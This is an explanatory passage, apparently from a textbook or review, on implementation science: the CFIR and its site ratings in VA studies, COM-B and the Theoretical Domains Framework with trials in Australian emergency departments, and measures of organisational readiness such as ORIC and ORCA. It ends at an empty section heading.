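Most of the CFIR's definitions start with "the degree to which", so someone has to look at a particular site to tell whether relative priority, for example, is a barrier or a facilitator there. Three of the four personal characteristics (capability, opportunity and motivation) come from COM-B, a general model of behaviour.

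The 2009 version had 39 constructs. Users found its coverage of the outer setting thin, and the revision added constructs for financing, local conditions and disruptive events such as the COVID-19 pandemic. One user described the old "culture" construct as an "I don't know where else this fits" bucket. Culture now has four subconstructs, one of which covers whether staff feel safe to experiment and learn. The revision also removed readiness for implementation, which depends on several other constructs.

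### From a question to a table of ratings

A CFIR study starts with a question and an implementation outcome. The researchers may predict what is likely to hinder a programme or identify what already has. Reardon and colleagues recommend an outcome measure that an outsider can assess, such as fidelity scores or administrative records. Without an outcome, researchers can list the barriers people reported but cannot tell which were associated with failure.

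The team then defines the boundaries between the domains for its project. For the talking therapy, the treatment manual belongs to the intervention and the training course to the implementation process, because the course ends once the therapists have learned the therapy. Weekly supervision is harder to place, but it is part of the intervention if the clinic plans to continue it for as long as it offers the therapy. If the team doesn't separate the intervention from the implementation process, it won't know after a failure whether to change the therapy or the way the clinic introduced it. The boundary between inner and outer setting also depends on the study. A hospital system is the outer setting when a study compares its clinics, but the inner setting when a study compares hospital systems.

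Reardon and colleagues advise teams to ask only about the constructs that are likely to matter or to vary between sites, and to add open questions, such as why the organisation is introducing the intervention. They recommend interviewing people with power or influence over implementation, usually managers, the leaders of the effort and the staff who deliver the intervention. Patients seldom have that power, so they are usually not interviewed, though Reardon and colleagues hope this will change. For now, the information such a study collects about patients' needs is mostly what staff believe about them.

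At least two analysts code the interviews, marking each passage with the construct it concerns, and settle disagreements by discussion. For each site, they summarise what people said about each construct and rate the construct from −2 (a strong barrier) to +2 (a strong facilitator). Surveys are quicker but give little detail, and researchers have not yet widely validated the questionnaires.

*Evaluation of a large-scale weight management program* (Damschroder and Lowery, 2013) gives the criteria for the ratings. A site is rated +2 or −2 on a construct when most interviewees, and at least two, give explicit examples of its influence. General remarks without examples are rated +1 or −1, as are mixed comments that lean one way overall. A zero can mean that the construct had no effect or that its good and bad effects cancelled out. The ratings therefore reflect both how strong an influence was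 and how concretely people described it, so a serious barrier that staff mention only vaguely may get the same rating as a minor one.

Finally, the researchers rank the sites by how successful they were and look for constructs whose ratings differ between the successful and unsuccessful sites. The table below shows invented ratings for five clinics that have introduced the talking therapy.

| Invented example | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C | Clinic D | Clinic E |
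|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Eligible patients offered the therapy** | **10%** | **15%** | **40%** | **70%** | **80%** |
| Relative advantage | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Compatibility | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Implementation leads | −2 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Available resources | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

Compatibility ratings clearly separate the clinics with higher uptake from those with lower uptake, so the managers of clinics A and B might start by asking how the therapy clashes with the working day. Staff at all five clinics already think the therapy is better than what they had, so more persuasion would probably achieve little. Clinic B has an excellent lead and still offers the therapy to few patients, so a good lead does not seem to be enough. The ratings for resources are the hardest to interpret. Every clinic is short of rooms and staff time, so the shortage cannot explain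 why clinic E does better than clinic A. It may still be holding all five back, but comparing the clinics cannot show this because they all have the same shortage.

### Two studies of American veterans' hospitals

Reardon and colleagues illustrate their methods with three studies, all from the US health service for military veterans (the VA), which also employs several of the CFIR's developers. In one, Damschroder and Lowery examined MOVE!, a weight management programme that the VA had sent to all its medical centres. In its second year, some hospitals had no participants and the most successful had 37 for every 1,000 eligible patients. The researchers interviewed 24 staff at five hospitals: two with strong programmes, two with weak ones and one that was starting again after a failed first attempt. One of the weak hospitals had at first looked successful because it was in the top quarter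 for participation, but its participants had received only an initial assessment.

Of the 31 constructs assessed, ten strongly distinguished the two strong programmes from the two weak ones. Six of the ten belonged to the inner setting, including relative priority, leaders' engagement, and working relationships and communication. Only one, relative advantage, concerned the programme itself. It scored −2 and +1 at the hospitals with weak programmes and +2 at both hospitals with strong ones. Staff at one hospital with a weak programme thought a community programme was better and sent their patients there. Staff at one hospital with a strong programme welcomed MOVE! because they had previously had nothing to offer patients who wanted more than an introductory class.

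*Implementation evaluation of the Telephone Lifestyle Coaching (TLC) program* (Damschroder, Reardon and colleagues, 2017) examines a service in which coaches from an outside company telephoned veterans about smoking, weight and other habits. The hospitals' main task was to refer patients, so the outcome was each hospital's referral rate. The researchers selected 12 of the 24 participating hospitals but, as Reardon and Domlyn report, lost one, leaving 11 for the analysis. These hospitals referred between 2.0 and 14.5 of every 1,000 primary care patients.

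Referral rates rose with the ratings for implementation leads (r = 0.65, p = 0.03) and for engaging key staff, mainly the primary care doctors who made the referrals (r = 0.66, p = 0.03). The r value measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if no real relationship existed. The interviews suggest why leads might matter. Three of the four hospitals with the highest rates had at least two people actively leading the effort. Two of the four with the lowest rates had vacancies in the relevant posts. The interviews also revealed that only doctors were allowed to refer patients at two of the three lowest-referring hospitals, a barrier that managers could remove. Nurses could also refer patients at the top hospitals.

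The correlation for leads depends heavily on two hospitals whose leads were rated −2 and whose referral rates were among the three lowest. Without them, the correlation falls to 0.33. The other hospital in the bottom three had a lead rated +2.

The two studies agree on little, which suggests that the same few factors do not decide success everywhere. Relative advantage stood out clearly in the MOVE! results but had no visible relationship with referrals to telephone coaching (r = −0.09). Planning was better at the strong MOVE! hospitals, but a higher rating for planning was associated with fewer referrals to coaching (r = −0.68). A hospital can evidently get a high rating for planning even when its plan is bad. Two of the lowest-referring hospitals had planned to start with distant clinics, where patients had the least access to other programmes, and then found that they had underestimated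 the effort of winning over staff there.

In the coaching paper, Damschroder and colleagues point to two themes common to both programmes: working relationships and communication, and the engagement of key staff. Even this overlap is poorly supported. Relationships and communication had a p-value of 0.13 in the coaching study, above the study's limit of 0.10 for a weak pattern, and Damschroder and Lowery had not found that engagement distinguished the MOVE! hospitals. Damschroder and colleagues suggest that the programmes were too different, since hospital teams ran MOVE! on site and an outside company did the coaching. That is plausible, but it also means a manager cannot safely borrow another programme's list of barriers.

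### How many patterns to expect by chance

The coaching study tested 22 constructs. Even if none were related to referrals, about 22 × 0.05 = 1.1 would be expected to reach p < 0.05 by chance. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one such false finding would be 1 − 0.95²² = 68%.

Four constructs reached that level: leads, engaging key staff, planning and the hospital's structure (r = 0.73, p = 0.01). Under the same assumption, there is only about a 2% chance of four or more doing so, so some of these associations are probably real. But the ratings for each hospital came from the same interviews, and cheerful interviewees may have raised several of them at once. This makes the chance of several false findings higher than 2%. No single result is secure either, because the smallest p-value was 0.010, and a common correction for multiple tests divides the threshold by the number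 of tests, giving 0.05 ÷ 22 = 0.0023.

Testing all 67 constructs and subconstructs of the 2022 version would produce about 3.4 false findings on average. Adding sites would not lower that number. Having few sites also makes real correlations hard to detect. With 11 hospitals, only correlations stronger than about 0.60 reach p < 0.05, so a construct whose true correlation was 0.5 would reach significance about one time in three. Correlations that do reach it will tend to look stronger than they are. The 0.65 correlation for leads has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The coaching study's most striking figure, a correlation of 0.98 between incentives and referrals, comes from three hospitals.

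The MOVE! study reports no p-values, but a similar calculation is possible. If someone ranked four hospitals at random on a construct, the two strong ones would take the top two places one time in six. Assuming no ties or missing ratings, about five of the 31 constructs would separate the hospitals by luck, whereas ten separated them in the study. Damschroder and Lowery acknowledge that their analysts sometimes knew which hospitals had done well when rating them. The analysts also often filed the same passage under leadership, priority and resources, so the ten constructs are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

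### Different routes to the same result

Correlating each construct with success separately can miss a simple rule when organisations succeed in different ways. In a hypothetical set of nine projects, three have support from national leaders only, three from local leaders only, and three from neither. All six projects with support succeed, and the three without it fail. Either kind of support is enough, yet each correlates with success at only 0.5, which would not reach p < 0.05 with nine projects.

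Configurational analysis finds rules of this sort by identifying combinations of conditions that consistently accompany success, and it allows for more than one such combination. Reardon and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Dodge and colleagues applied it to VA projects on access to care. Projects consistently achieved full or partial implementation if they had engaged national VA leaders, had the commitment of local hospital leaders, or both. For a team with an indifferent hospital director, this is more useful than an average effect of "leadership" because it suggests turning to national leaders instead.

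The method needs many sites, since every added construct doubles the number of possible combinations. Five constructs that are either present or absent give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024. With ten constructs, a study of a dozen hospitals would leave nearly all the combinations empty, and several different rules might fit the same data. Damschroder and Lowery noticed that each of their four strong and weak hospitals had its own mix of strengths and weaknesses, but they had too few hospitals to generalise.

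### What users think of the framework

Before the 2022 revision, the developers sent a questionnaire to 334 authors who had published work on the CFIR, and 134 completed it. Half of those who answered the question said the framework was easy for implementation researchers to use, but only 16% said it was easy for people outside the field. When asked whether it was more complicated than necessary, 16% said yes and 43% said partly (58% combined, due to rounding). One respondent had been trying to use the CFIR for more than five years and found it harder to interpret over time. Another thought that people blamed the framework for difficulties that come from implementation research itself.

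Other ratings were higher. Of those who answered, 81% thought that the CFIR applied to different types of intervention, 77% that it was useful for reporting barriers and facilitators, and 59% that it helped to compare findings across studies. These opinions may well be too favourable, because all the respondents had used the framework long enough to publish. They also concern the 2009 version. Many respondents wanted additions as well as simplicity, and Damschroder and colleagues mostly made the additions, so the list grew longer. A hospital manager without a research team would probably need help to use it.

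### Lists without causes or weights

The main objection to barriers-and-facilitators research is that a manager cannot tell from a list of barriers which one to remove, and the early use of the CFIR supports this objection. Kirk, Kelley and colleagues (2016), in *A systematic review of the use of the Consolidated Framework*, found 429 articles that had cited the CFIR by January 2015. Only 26 were empirical studies that had used it to collect, analyse or report their data. Fifteen of the 26 measured no outcome, and only six tested whether any construct was related to one. Three explained how they had chosen their constructs. The reviewers could not combine the results to see which constructs mattered and when, because too many studies did not specify what they had used. These counts are more than ten years old, but misuse of the CFIR was still one of the reasons for writing the 2025 guide.

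Comparing sites by outcome partly answers the objection, because it gives the barriers rough weights, but it does not establish what caused what. Fifteen of the 26 studies took place after implementation and only two before it, so most interviewees already knew how things had turned out. As a precaution, the analysts in the coaching study did not see referral rates until they had finished rating. The interviewees, however, were not blinded. They spoke to the researchers during the first year of referrals, and staff at a hospital where the programme was going well may have praised its leaders for that reason.

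Asking earlier avoids this problem and leaves time to act on the answers. Kirk and colleagues describe a team that interviewed clinic staff before introducing a programme for monitoring blood pressure at home. The programme depended on a pharmacist in each clinic, but many clinics did not have one, so the team looked for ways to redesign the programme.

Another weakness of the CFIR is its reliance on perceptions. In the 2022 update, Damschroder and colleagues accept that answers will mix fact with judgement. Whether a hospital has electronic records is a fact, but how well they support its work is partly a matter of opinion. Opinion is what matters for some constructs, since a doctor who considers a programme inferior is unlikely to refer patients to it, whatever the trials found. But it can mislead when the aim is to measure something like resources. All five MOVE! hospitals were short of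 resources, but staff at the strong ones saw the shortage as a problem they could overcome, and their hospitals got better ratings for resources. A manager who read those ratings as a measure of staff and rooms might conclude that resources made the difference, when morale may have mattered as much. Checking interviews against budgets and staffing records would help separate the two. Questionnaires do not yet solve the problem, since Damschroder and colleagues cite reviews that all found significant gaps in the available measures.

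The developers largely accept the criticism about causes. They call for theories of how the constructs affect one another and for reviews of the accumulated evidence. Some researchers have begun to record such links. Kerins and colleagues, for example, reviewed studies of menu labelling in the food industry and produced a version of the CFIR that shows relationships between constructs. A more modest defence of the framework is that a checklist stops people from overlooking things. Kirk and colleagues report that some teams who had used the CFIR to write their interview questions believed they would otherwise have missed important factors or asked about irrelevant ones. Teams that used it only for the analysis found that they had not measured factors that turned out to matter.

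The most direct test of a diagnosis is to remove the supposed barrier and see whether implementation improves. The VA's prevention centre adopted some of the recommendations from the MOVE! study, but when Damschroder and Lowery published their results, nobody had systematically evaluated whether the changes had helped.

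## Explaining what individual practitioners do with COM-B and the Theoretical Domains Framework

In the telephone coaching study, veterans' hospitals could refer patients only if individual doctors or nurses decided to. Researchers often use two psychological tools to find out why a practitioner does or does not do something. COM-B sorts the influences on behaviour into capability, opportunity and motivation. The Theoretical Domains Framework (TDF) divides the same influences into 14 domains. Before using either, researchers have to state exactly which behaviour they want to explain.

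### Stating the behaviour exactly

*Action, actor, context, target, time (AACTT)* (Presseau, McCleary and colleagues, 2019) recommends specifying what someone does (the action), who does it (the actor), the setting (the context), the person they do it for (the target), and when or how often they do it (the time). An instruction to record the blood pressure of people with diabetes gives only the action and the target, so a doctor and a nurse could each read it and assume that the other was responsible.

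The table sets out two descriptions of another behaviour that Presseau and colleagues discuss, the treatment of high blood pressure.

| Element | Vague description | Exact description |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Improve prescribing for blood pressure | Increase the dose of a drug the patient already takes |
| Actor | Not stated | Family doctor |
| Context | Not stated | Annual diabetes review |
| Target | Patients with type 2 diabetes | The doctor's own patients with type 2 diabetes |
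| Time | Not stated | When blood pressure is above 140/80 mmHg despite earlier treatment |

Suppose a researcher asks the staff of a medical practice what stops them from improving prescribing. One doctor might mention the side effects of adding a second drug, and another might mention patients who miss appointments. A nurse who cannot prescribe might guess at the doctors' reasons. These answers concern three different behaviours, and the combined list of barriers may not fit any of them. If the researcher asked instead about raising the dose at the annual review, they might learn that doctors distrust a single high reading and wait for another.

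Researchers often don't fully specify the behaviour they want to change. Presseau and colleagues cite a review of 67 reports on changing the behaviour of health professionals, of which 69% clearly specified the action. Only five reports gave all four elements of an older scheme, which did not include the actor. *Specifying behavioural and strategy components of de-implementation efforts targeting low-value prescribing practices* reviews 11 studies, five of which omitted the time or left it unclear.

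### Capability, opportunity and motivation

*The behaviour change wheel* (Michie, van Stralen and West, 2011) introduced COM-B, a model of what must be in place for a behaviour to occur. The model draws on a 1991 meeting of behavioural theorists and on American criminal law, under which a prosecutor must show that the accused had means, opportunity and motive. Each of the three components has two parts. The table illustrates each part with an invented reason why a nurse might not give insulin to a stroke patient with high blood sugar, and the last column lists the matching TDF domains.

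| Part of COM-B | What it covers | Invented barrier | TDF domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological capability | Knowledge and the ability to reason | The nurse does not know at what level to start insulin | Knowledge; Skills; Memory, attention and decision processes; Behavioural regulation |
| Physical capability | Physical skill or strength | The nurse cannot set up the infusion | Skills |
| Physical opportunity | Time, equipment and surroundings | No infusion pump is free | Environmental context and resources |
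| Social opportunity | Other people and the culture | Colleagues leave blood sugar to the stroke unit | Social influences |
| Reflective motivation | Plans and conscious judgements | The nurse doubts that insulin helps | Social/professional role and identity; Beliefs about capabilities; Optimism; Beliefs about consequences; Intentions; Goals |
| Automatic motivation | Emotions, impulses and habits | The nurse is afraid of causing low blood sugar | Social/professional role and identity; Optimism; Reinforcement; Emotion |

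Capability and opportunity can influence motivation, and performing a behaviour can change all three. For example, a nurse who has given insulin several times may become more skilled and less afraid, and colleagues may start to expect the nurse to do it. Michie and colleagues consider every part except reflective motivation necessary for a behaviour, since people can act out of habit without deciding to.

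Michie and colleagues illustrate the approach with a study of general practitioners (GPs) who were supposed to advise smokers to quit. Only one factor, concern about harming the relationship with the patient, explained a significant share of the variation in how often GPs gave advice. Michie and colleagues would look at the whole situation rather than just try to reduce that concern. GPs know how to give the advice and broadly approve of it, but giving it brings little emotional reward, nothing prompts them to do it, and they are short of time.

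Like the shortage of rooms at the five imaginary clinics, a shortage of time that affects all GPs may hold them all back without explaining why some give more advice than others. COM-B can reveal such shared barriers because it starts from what the behaviour requires rather than from how people differ. But someone has to judge how much each barrier matters without a correlation to go by.

### How experts built the Theoretical Domains Framework

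Psychologists have produced many overlapping theories of behaviour, and a researcher who picks one may miss an influence that only another theory covers. The Theoretical Domains Framework (TDF) brings these theories together in one list. Cane, O'Connor and Michie (2012) describe in *Validation of the theoretical domains framework for use in behaviour change* how 18 psychological theorists developed the first version, published in 2005, with 16 health service researchers and 30 health psychologists. The group identified 33 theories and 128 constructs, such as self-confidence and social pressure, and sorted the constructs into 12 domains by consensus.

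For the 2012 revision, Cane and colleagues recruited 37 behaviour change experts who did not know the original framework. Nineteen sorted 112 constructs into their own groups, and the other 18 sorted them into the 12 existing domains. Based on the results, Cane and colleagues split three domains. "Motivation and goals" became "intentions" and "goals", "reinforcement" separated from "beliefs about consequences", and "optimism" separated from "beliefs about capabilities". They dropped "nature of the behaviours" because it matched none of the groups the first 19 experts created, and the other 18 assigned only one construct to it. The revised framework has 14 domains containing 84 constructs, six of which appear twice. Three experts independently matched the domains to the parts of COM-B and agreed completely.

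Researchers usually apply the TDF by interviewing practitioners and assigning each barrier they mention to a domain, but a questionnaire is quicker. *Using behaviour change and implementation science to address low referral rates* describes a project that used one at two Australian hospitals. Staff were supposed to refer bowel cancer patients to a genetic clinic if a test showed a high risk of Lynch syndrome, an inherited susceptibility to cancer. One hospital had referred only one of 14 such patients in a year. The main barriers identified by the questionnaire included the working environment, memory and decision-making, and skills. But only 36 of the 71 staff replied, and those who had forgotten about referrals may have been less likely to answer.

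### From a diagnosis to a set of techniques

Michie and colleagues designed the Behaviour Change Wheel to help planners move from a diagnosis to a remedy. COM-B is at its centre, surrounded by nine "intervention functions", or ways of changing behaviour. An outer ring holds seven kinds of policy that can support these functions, such as guidelines, legislation and taxation. They use "intervention" to mean any activity intended to change behaviour, so their interventions are implementation strategies when the behaviour is a practitioner's use of a proven practice.

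The nine functions are:

- *education*, which imparts knowledge, and *training*, which imparts skills
- *persuasion*, which uses communication to arouse feelings or prompt action
- *incentivisation*, which creates an expectation of reward, and *coercion*, which creates an expectation of punishment or cost
- *restriction*, which uses rules to limit what people can do
- *environmental restructuring*, which changes the physical or social surroundings
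- *modelling*, which gives people an example to imitate
- *enablement*, which covers other ways of increasing people's means or removing barriers.

A table links each part of COM-B to the intervention functions that might change it. It lists education, persuasion, incentivisation and coercion for reflective motivation, and restriction, environmental restructuring and enablement for physical opportunity. If a planner finds that GPs approve of advising smokers but have little time and no reminder, the planner would therefore look beyond education, perhaps to an on-screen prompt, which is a form of environmental restructuring. A guideline could then require practices to install it.

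The planner still has to fill in the details using behaviour change techniques, the smallest components of a strategy. One taxonomy lists 93 of them in 16 categories, according to *Identifying barriers to the educational role of midwives in Cyprus*. *The multimorbidity collaborative medication review and decision making (MyComrade) study* was a pilot trial that aimed to get GPs to review the medicines of patients with several illnesses. To address a barrier in psychological capability, the designers chose the technique "practical social support", which here meant that each GP did the review with a colleague.

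Michie and colleagues derived the links between COM-B and the functions from a theory of motivation, not from trials comparing the functions. They did test whether people could use the categories consistently. Two of them independently classified the parts of England's 2010 tobacco control strategy and of national guidance on obesity, and agreed on 88% and 79% respectively. Two outside policy experts matched the agreed answers for the tobacco strategy in 85% and 75% of cases. This suggests that people can label an existing strategy in much the same way, but the tests didn't measure whether the Wheel helps anyone choose a better one.

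### Two trials in Australian emergency departments

*Development of a theory-informed implementation intervention* (Craig, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) describes in unusual detail how a team identified barriers and then chose techniques to address them. The team wanted emergency departments to follow guidelines for stroke patients more closely. It specified 12 behaviours, including checking patients' temperature at least every four hours and giving insulin within an hour to those whose blood sugar exceeded 10 mmol/L. The people listed as responsible for insulin included emergency nurses, stroke nurses and endocrinologists, so the team had described the behaviour exactly without settling who should do it.

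The researchers held a one-hour workshop at each of 13 hospitals, with 105 staff in all, and asked what hindered each behaviour and what might help. Staff named 76 barriers, which the researchers assigned to 13 of the 14 TDF domains. One researcher coded the transcripts, a second tried out the coding scheme on five of them, and a third checked all the assignments.

The team went straight from domains to techniques, skipping the Wheel's nine functions, and used published tables of suitable techniques for each domain. Five researchers then picked the techniques that seemed feasible and acceptable in an emergency department. Because this could take two and a half hours per behaviour, or 30 hours for all 12, they did it only for insulin, and Craig then applied their choices to the other 11. A technique went onto the list if at least one of the five had picked it. The final strategy contained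 27 techniques, delivered through workshops, education, local opinion leaders, reminders and support for the hospitals.

The shortcut weakened the link between diagnosis and remedy. The team chose giving insulin as the behaviour for the panel's task because the barriers to it covered 11 of the 13 domains. But two behaviours can have barriers in the same domain and still need different remedies. A nurse may skip a temperature check because the ward is busy, and delay insulin because a doctor hasn't prescribed it yet. Both barriers could count as "environmental context and resources", but a reminder would help only with the first.

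The strategy failed in a randomised trial of 26 emergency departments. *Process evaluation of an implementation trial* reports no significant difference in death or dependency after 90 days between patients in the two groups, and no improvement in how clinicians carried out the main stroke care practices. The hospitals had received the strategy as planned, and a similar programme had worked in stroke units. Since clinicians' behaviour did not change, the result is not evidence against the stroke care practices. Either the team had misjudged the barriers or its techniques were too weak to overcome them.

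Another Australian team had more success with patients who had minor head injuries. In *Evaluation of a targeted, theory-informed implementation intervention* (2019), Bosch, McKenzie and colleagues assigned 14 emergency departments to a strategy based on TDF interviews and 17 to a control group that received only a guideline and reminders to record data. In the first group, local opinion leaders attended a one-day workshop and then trained their colleagues for three months. The researchers checked the records of 1,943 patients for three recommended practices.

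| Practice | Difference from control group, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full screening for memory loss after the injury | +14 | 8 to 19 |
| Appropriate use of CT scans | +3.2 | −3.7 to 10 |
| Written information for patients going home | +3.1 | −3.0 to 9.3 |

For memory screening, the odds ratio of 20.1 and the difference of 14 percentage points together imply that roughly 1% of patients in the control group and 15% in the intervention group received the full screening. The improvement was real, but most patients still did not receive the full screening. The trial found no clear improvement in the other two practices, although the confidence intervals include gains of up to about 10 percentage points. Patients' anxiety was 0.52 points lower on a 21-point scale, a difference of little clinical significance even if it was not due to chance.

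*General practice chlamydia testing* cites a randomised trial in which an educational programme designed with the Wheel significantly increased screening for alcohol problems compared with a waiting list. None of the three trials included a strategy of similar intensity designed without the psychological analysis, so they don't show how much that analysis contributed. Training and opinion leaders are common choices with or without the TDF.

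### Objections and the developers' replies

Interviews can capture only the influences that people are aware of and willing to mention. In a pilot interview during the TDF's development, a midwife said that she monitored babies' heartbeats electronically during labour automatically, prompted by seeing the machine in the delivery room. Many people would not recognise such a cue, and might give a respectable reason for a habit. Michie and colleagues can reply that COM-B includes automatic motivation, which popular earlier theories neglected. Presseau and colleagues add that questions about a specific time and place may produce more valid answers, especially about habits. But the evidence about habit still comes mostly from what people say. A hospital could learn more by moving the machine out of the room and counting how often midwives fetch it.

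The domains also overlap, which makes coding less reliable. Cane and colleagues measured how distinct the experts' groups were using the silhouette value, which is near 1 when constructs fit their own group much better than the next one and near 0 when they fit both about equally well. The best grouping averaged 0.29, and by the standard they cite, anything below 0.50 indicates a weak structure. "Knowledge" did not form a group at all. In defense of the domains, they note that experts placed constructs in the weaker ones consistently once they could see the labels, and that 74 of the 112 constructs belonged strongly to a single group. But even with labels, agreement between the experts was only fair for most domains, and lower for some.

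When domains overlap, the choice between them can determine the remedy. Craig and colleagues assigned any barrier that fitted several domains to the most relevant one. If a nurse says that insulin is the stroke team's job, a coder could choose "social/professional role and identity" or "social influences". The main table that Craig and colleagues used listed no techniques for the first domain, so they had to use another table. Experts also disagree about how techniques relate to theories. In *Do Combinations of Behavior Change Techniques That Occur Frequently in Interventions*, 25 experts rated 194 pairings of a theory with a group of techniques. They reached consensus on eight, judging four to be linked and four not.

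A more serious worry for managers is that the tools may lead people to treat organisational problems as personal ones. Eight of the 14 domains concern motivation and only two concern opportunity, so a hospital's staffing, equipment and workflow all fall under the single domain "environmental context and resources". Michie and colleagues reply that COM-B gives external influences the same status as internal ones. Presseau and colleagues go further, treating organisational factors as the behaviour of other people. Nurses can clean their hands only if leaders set a policy, managers buy the gel and maintenance staff refill the dispensers, and researchers can describe and study each of these actions in the same way.

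This is a good reply if researchers do follow the chain upwards. Interviews with nurses alone will show that the dispensers are empty, but not why nobody refills them. Craig and colleagues chose behaviours that clinicians could change, but one of these, moving patients out of the emergency department within four hours, also depends on whether the stroke unit has a free bed. Bosch and colleagues added a separate organisational model to the TDF when they designed their strategy. The CFIR can serve the same purpose.

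COM-B may also be too general for any result to refute it. Michie and colleagues define opportunity as all the factors outside a person that make a behaviour possible or prompt it, and motivation as all the brain processes that energise and direct behaviour. With definitions this broad, a researcher can always attribute a failure to a missing component. *Integrating smoking cessation support during lung cancer diagnostic workup* reports a trial in which brief training may have improved how staff saw their opportunities to help patients quit, but did not consistently change what they did. A defender of COM-B could say the staff still lacked motivation or their real opportunities had not changed.

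Users disagree about what COM-B claims. *A-I-D for cascades*, a project on prescribing in primary care, interprets it to mean that capability and opportunity must come before motivation, whereas Michie and colleagues write only that capability and opportunity can influence motivation.

Michie and colleagues anticipated some of this criticism. They write that whether such a framework is useful is an empirical question, and that refusing to try would leave the field to "opinion and fashion". They expect something better to replace the Wheel eventually, and propose to judge it by whether it helps people choose suitable strategies more efficiently. A specific diagnosis made with COM-B can be wrong. For example, a team might conclude that GPs fail to advise smokers because nothing reminds them. If an on-screen prompt then makes no difference, the team has learned something about those GPs, but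 the result doesn't refute COM-B.

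## Judging whether an organisation is ready to change

COM-B can help explain why one doctor does not raise a patient's dose, but some changes work only if a whole organisation makes them. A hospital gains little from electronic records if half its wards stay on paper. Before such a change, managers often want to know whether the organisation is ready. Management writers had long urged them to build readiness, and some blamed a lack of it for half of all failed large-scale changes. Weiner (2009) found limited scientific support for this advice and no clear account of what readiness was, and tried to give one in *A theory of organizational readiness for change*.

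### Commitment and confidence

Weiner defines readiness as a state of mind that an organisation's members share. It consists of their joint resolve to carry out a change (commitment) and their confidence that they can do so together (change efficacy).

Commitment depends mainly on how much people value the change, and their reasons can differ. One nurse may expect electronic records to prevent errors, while another trusts the manager who supports the switch. People may also commit because they feel obliged or have no choice, but Weiner considers commitment strongest when they want the change. He cites Herscovitch and Meyer, who found that employees who wanted a change were more likely to volunteer for extra work and promote the change to others.

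Confidence depends on three judgements people make: whether they know what the change will take, whether they have the staff, money, equipment and information for it, and whether they can do it in their present situation, given the time available and the internal politics. Resources therefore affect readiness through people's judgement of them, so two hospitals with equal resources, which Weiner calls "capacity", can differ in readiness.

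Weiner treats readiness as specific to a particular change, because people value some changes more than others and feel more able to make some than others. A hospital that is willing to experiment and has good relations between managers and doctors might be ready for electronic records but not for a new appointment system. A good record with past changes can raise commitment and confidence but does not guarantee either.

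Weiner's theory covers changes that require coordinated work. For practices that a clinician can take up alone, such as advising smokers to quit or examining the feet of patients with diabetes, he recommends theories of individual behaviour. He also accepts that a ready organisation can fail, because staff may overestimate what they can do, or the intervention may not work even when they deliver it well.

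### Two questionnaires, ORIC and ORCA

Shea, Jacobs and colleagues (2014) turned the theory into a questionnaire, ORIC, in *Organizational readiness for implementing change*. Staff rate statements about a named change from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). A typical commitment item is "We are committed to implementing this change", while a confidence item covers whether people feel they can "coordinate tasks so that implementation goes smoothly". The items refer to the group because someone may feel ready but doubt that their colleagues are. The commitment and confidence scales are averaged separately, and Shea and colleagues advise against combining them.

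Shea and colleagues tested ORIC in stages. First, 98 students judged whether each statement matched the concept behind it. Another 140 students read descriptions of imaginary hospitals and answered as if they worked there. Two of the 12 statements did not fit the confidence scale and were dropped, leaving five for each scale. Finally, 311 employees of international aid organisations answered nine of the ten remaining statements about a plan to monitor health programmes with mobile technology (the tenth was left out of the survey by mistake). Answers within each scale were closely related, with reliability coefficients of 0.91 for commitment and 0.89 for confidence, where 1 is the maximum. These tests show that ORIC measures two related attitudes consistently, but they left the question of whether those attitudes affect implementation to later research.

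The Organizational Readiness to Change Assessment (ORCA) is much longer than ORIC. It has 74 items and grew out of three improvement projects in the American veterans' health service, according to *Organizational readiness for change* (Caci, Nyantakyi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 47 health care studies. Its three scales come from the PARIHS framework and cover the evidence for the change, the context in which staff will make it, and the facilitation (active support) they receive. Shea and colleagues describe ORCA as reliable and valid, and suggest checking ORIC against it.

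ORIC and ORCA are both called measures of readiness, but they measure different things. ORCA includes culture and resources, which in Weiner's theory influence readiness but are not part of it. A well-staffed clinic whose therapists do not want a new therapy could score high on ORCA's resource items and low on ORIC. ORCA's breadth may help a manager find what to fix, whereas ORIC is short enough to repeat. Of the studies Caci and colleagues reviewed, eighteen used ORIC and five used ORCA. Most of the others used older scales or their own questions, so a finding about "readiness" in one study may not apply to another.

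### Two teams with the same average

If readiness is a shared state, an average alone is not enough to measure it. Suppose two teams of eight complete the five commitment items about the talking therapy, and each person gives the same answer to all five items.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Variance of the answers | 2 ÷ 7 = 0.29 | 14 ÷ 7 = 2.0 |
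| Variance ÷ variance of random answers (v) | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| Agreement index | 0.97 | 0 |

The index compares the spread of answers with the spread expected if people chose at random. With five equally likely options, random answers have a variance of (5² − 1) ÷ 12 = 2. For a scale of J items, the index is J(1 − v) ÷ [J(1 − v) + v], which gives 0.97 for team A. Team B's members disagree as much as people answering at random, so their index is 0.

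Nobody in team B chose 4, so the average describes none of its members. Under Weiner's theory, the team has no shared readiness, high or low, and a researcher should study smaller groups or the disagreement itself. A manager should find out who the three doubters are. If they are the doctors who refer patients, the therapy may reach almost nobody, however keen the five therapists are. But the disagreement may not matter if the doubters' work has little to do with the therapy, so the theory may demand more agreement than some changes need. Shea and colleagues list whether everyone has to be ready as an open question.

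Two of the aid organisations resembled these teams. Their average commitment scores were nearly identical, at 4.02 and 4.03, but their agreement indices were 0.57 and 0.81. Only the second index was higher than chance would readily produce. Of the ten organisations with enough respondents, eight passed this test on both scales.

Colleagues can pass the agreement test without giving similar answers, because the formula gives longer scales higher values for the same variation. If answers vary half as much as random ones, the index is 0.5 for one item but 0.83 for five. The aid organisations averaged 0.82 on both scales, which Shea and colleagues call strong agreement, but answers at that level still vary about half as much as random ones.

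Readiness scores must also differ between organisations to be useful for comparing them. Differences between organisations accounted for about 9% of the variation in people's commitment scores, but only 2% of the variation in their confidence scores. Confidence therefore varied too little between these organisations to help explain why one did better than another.

### Whether readiness scores predict implementation

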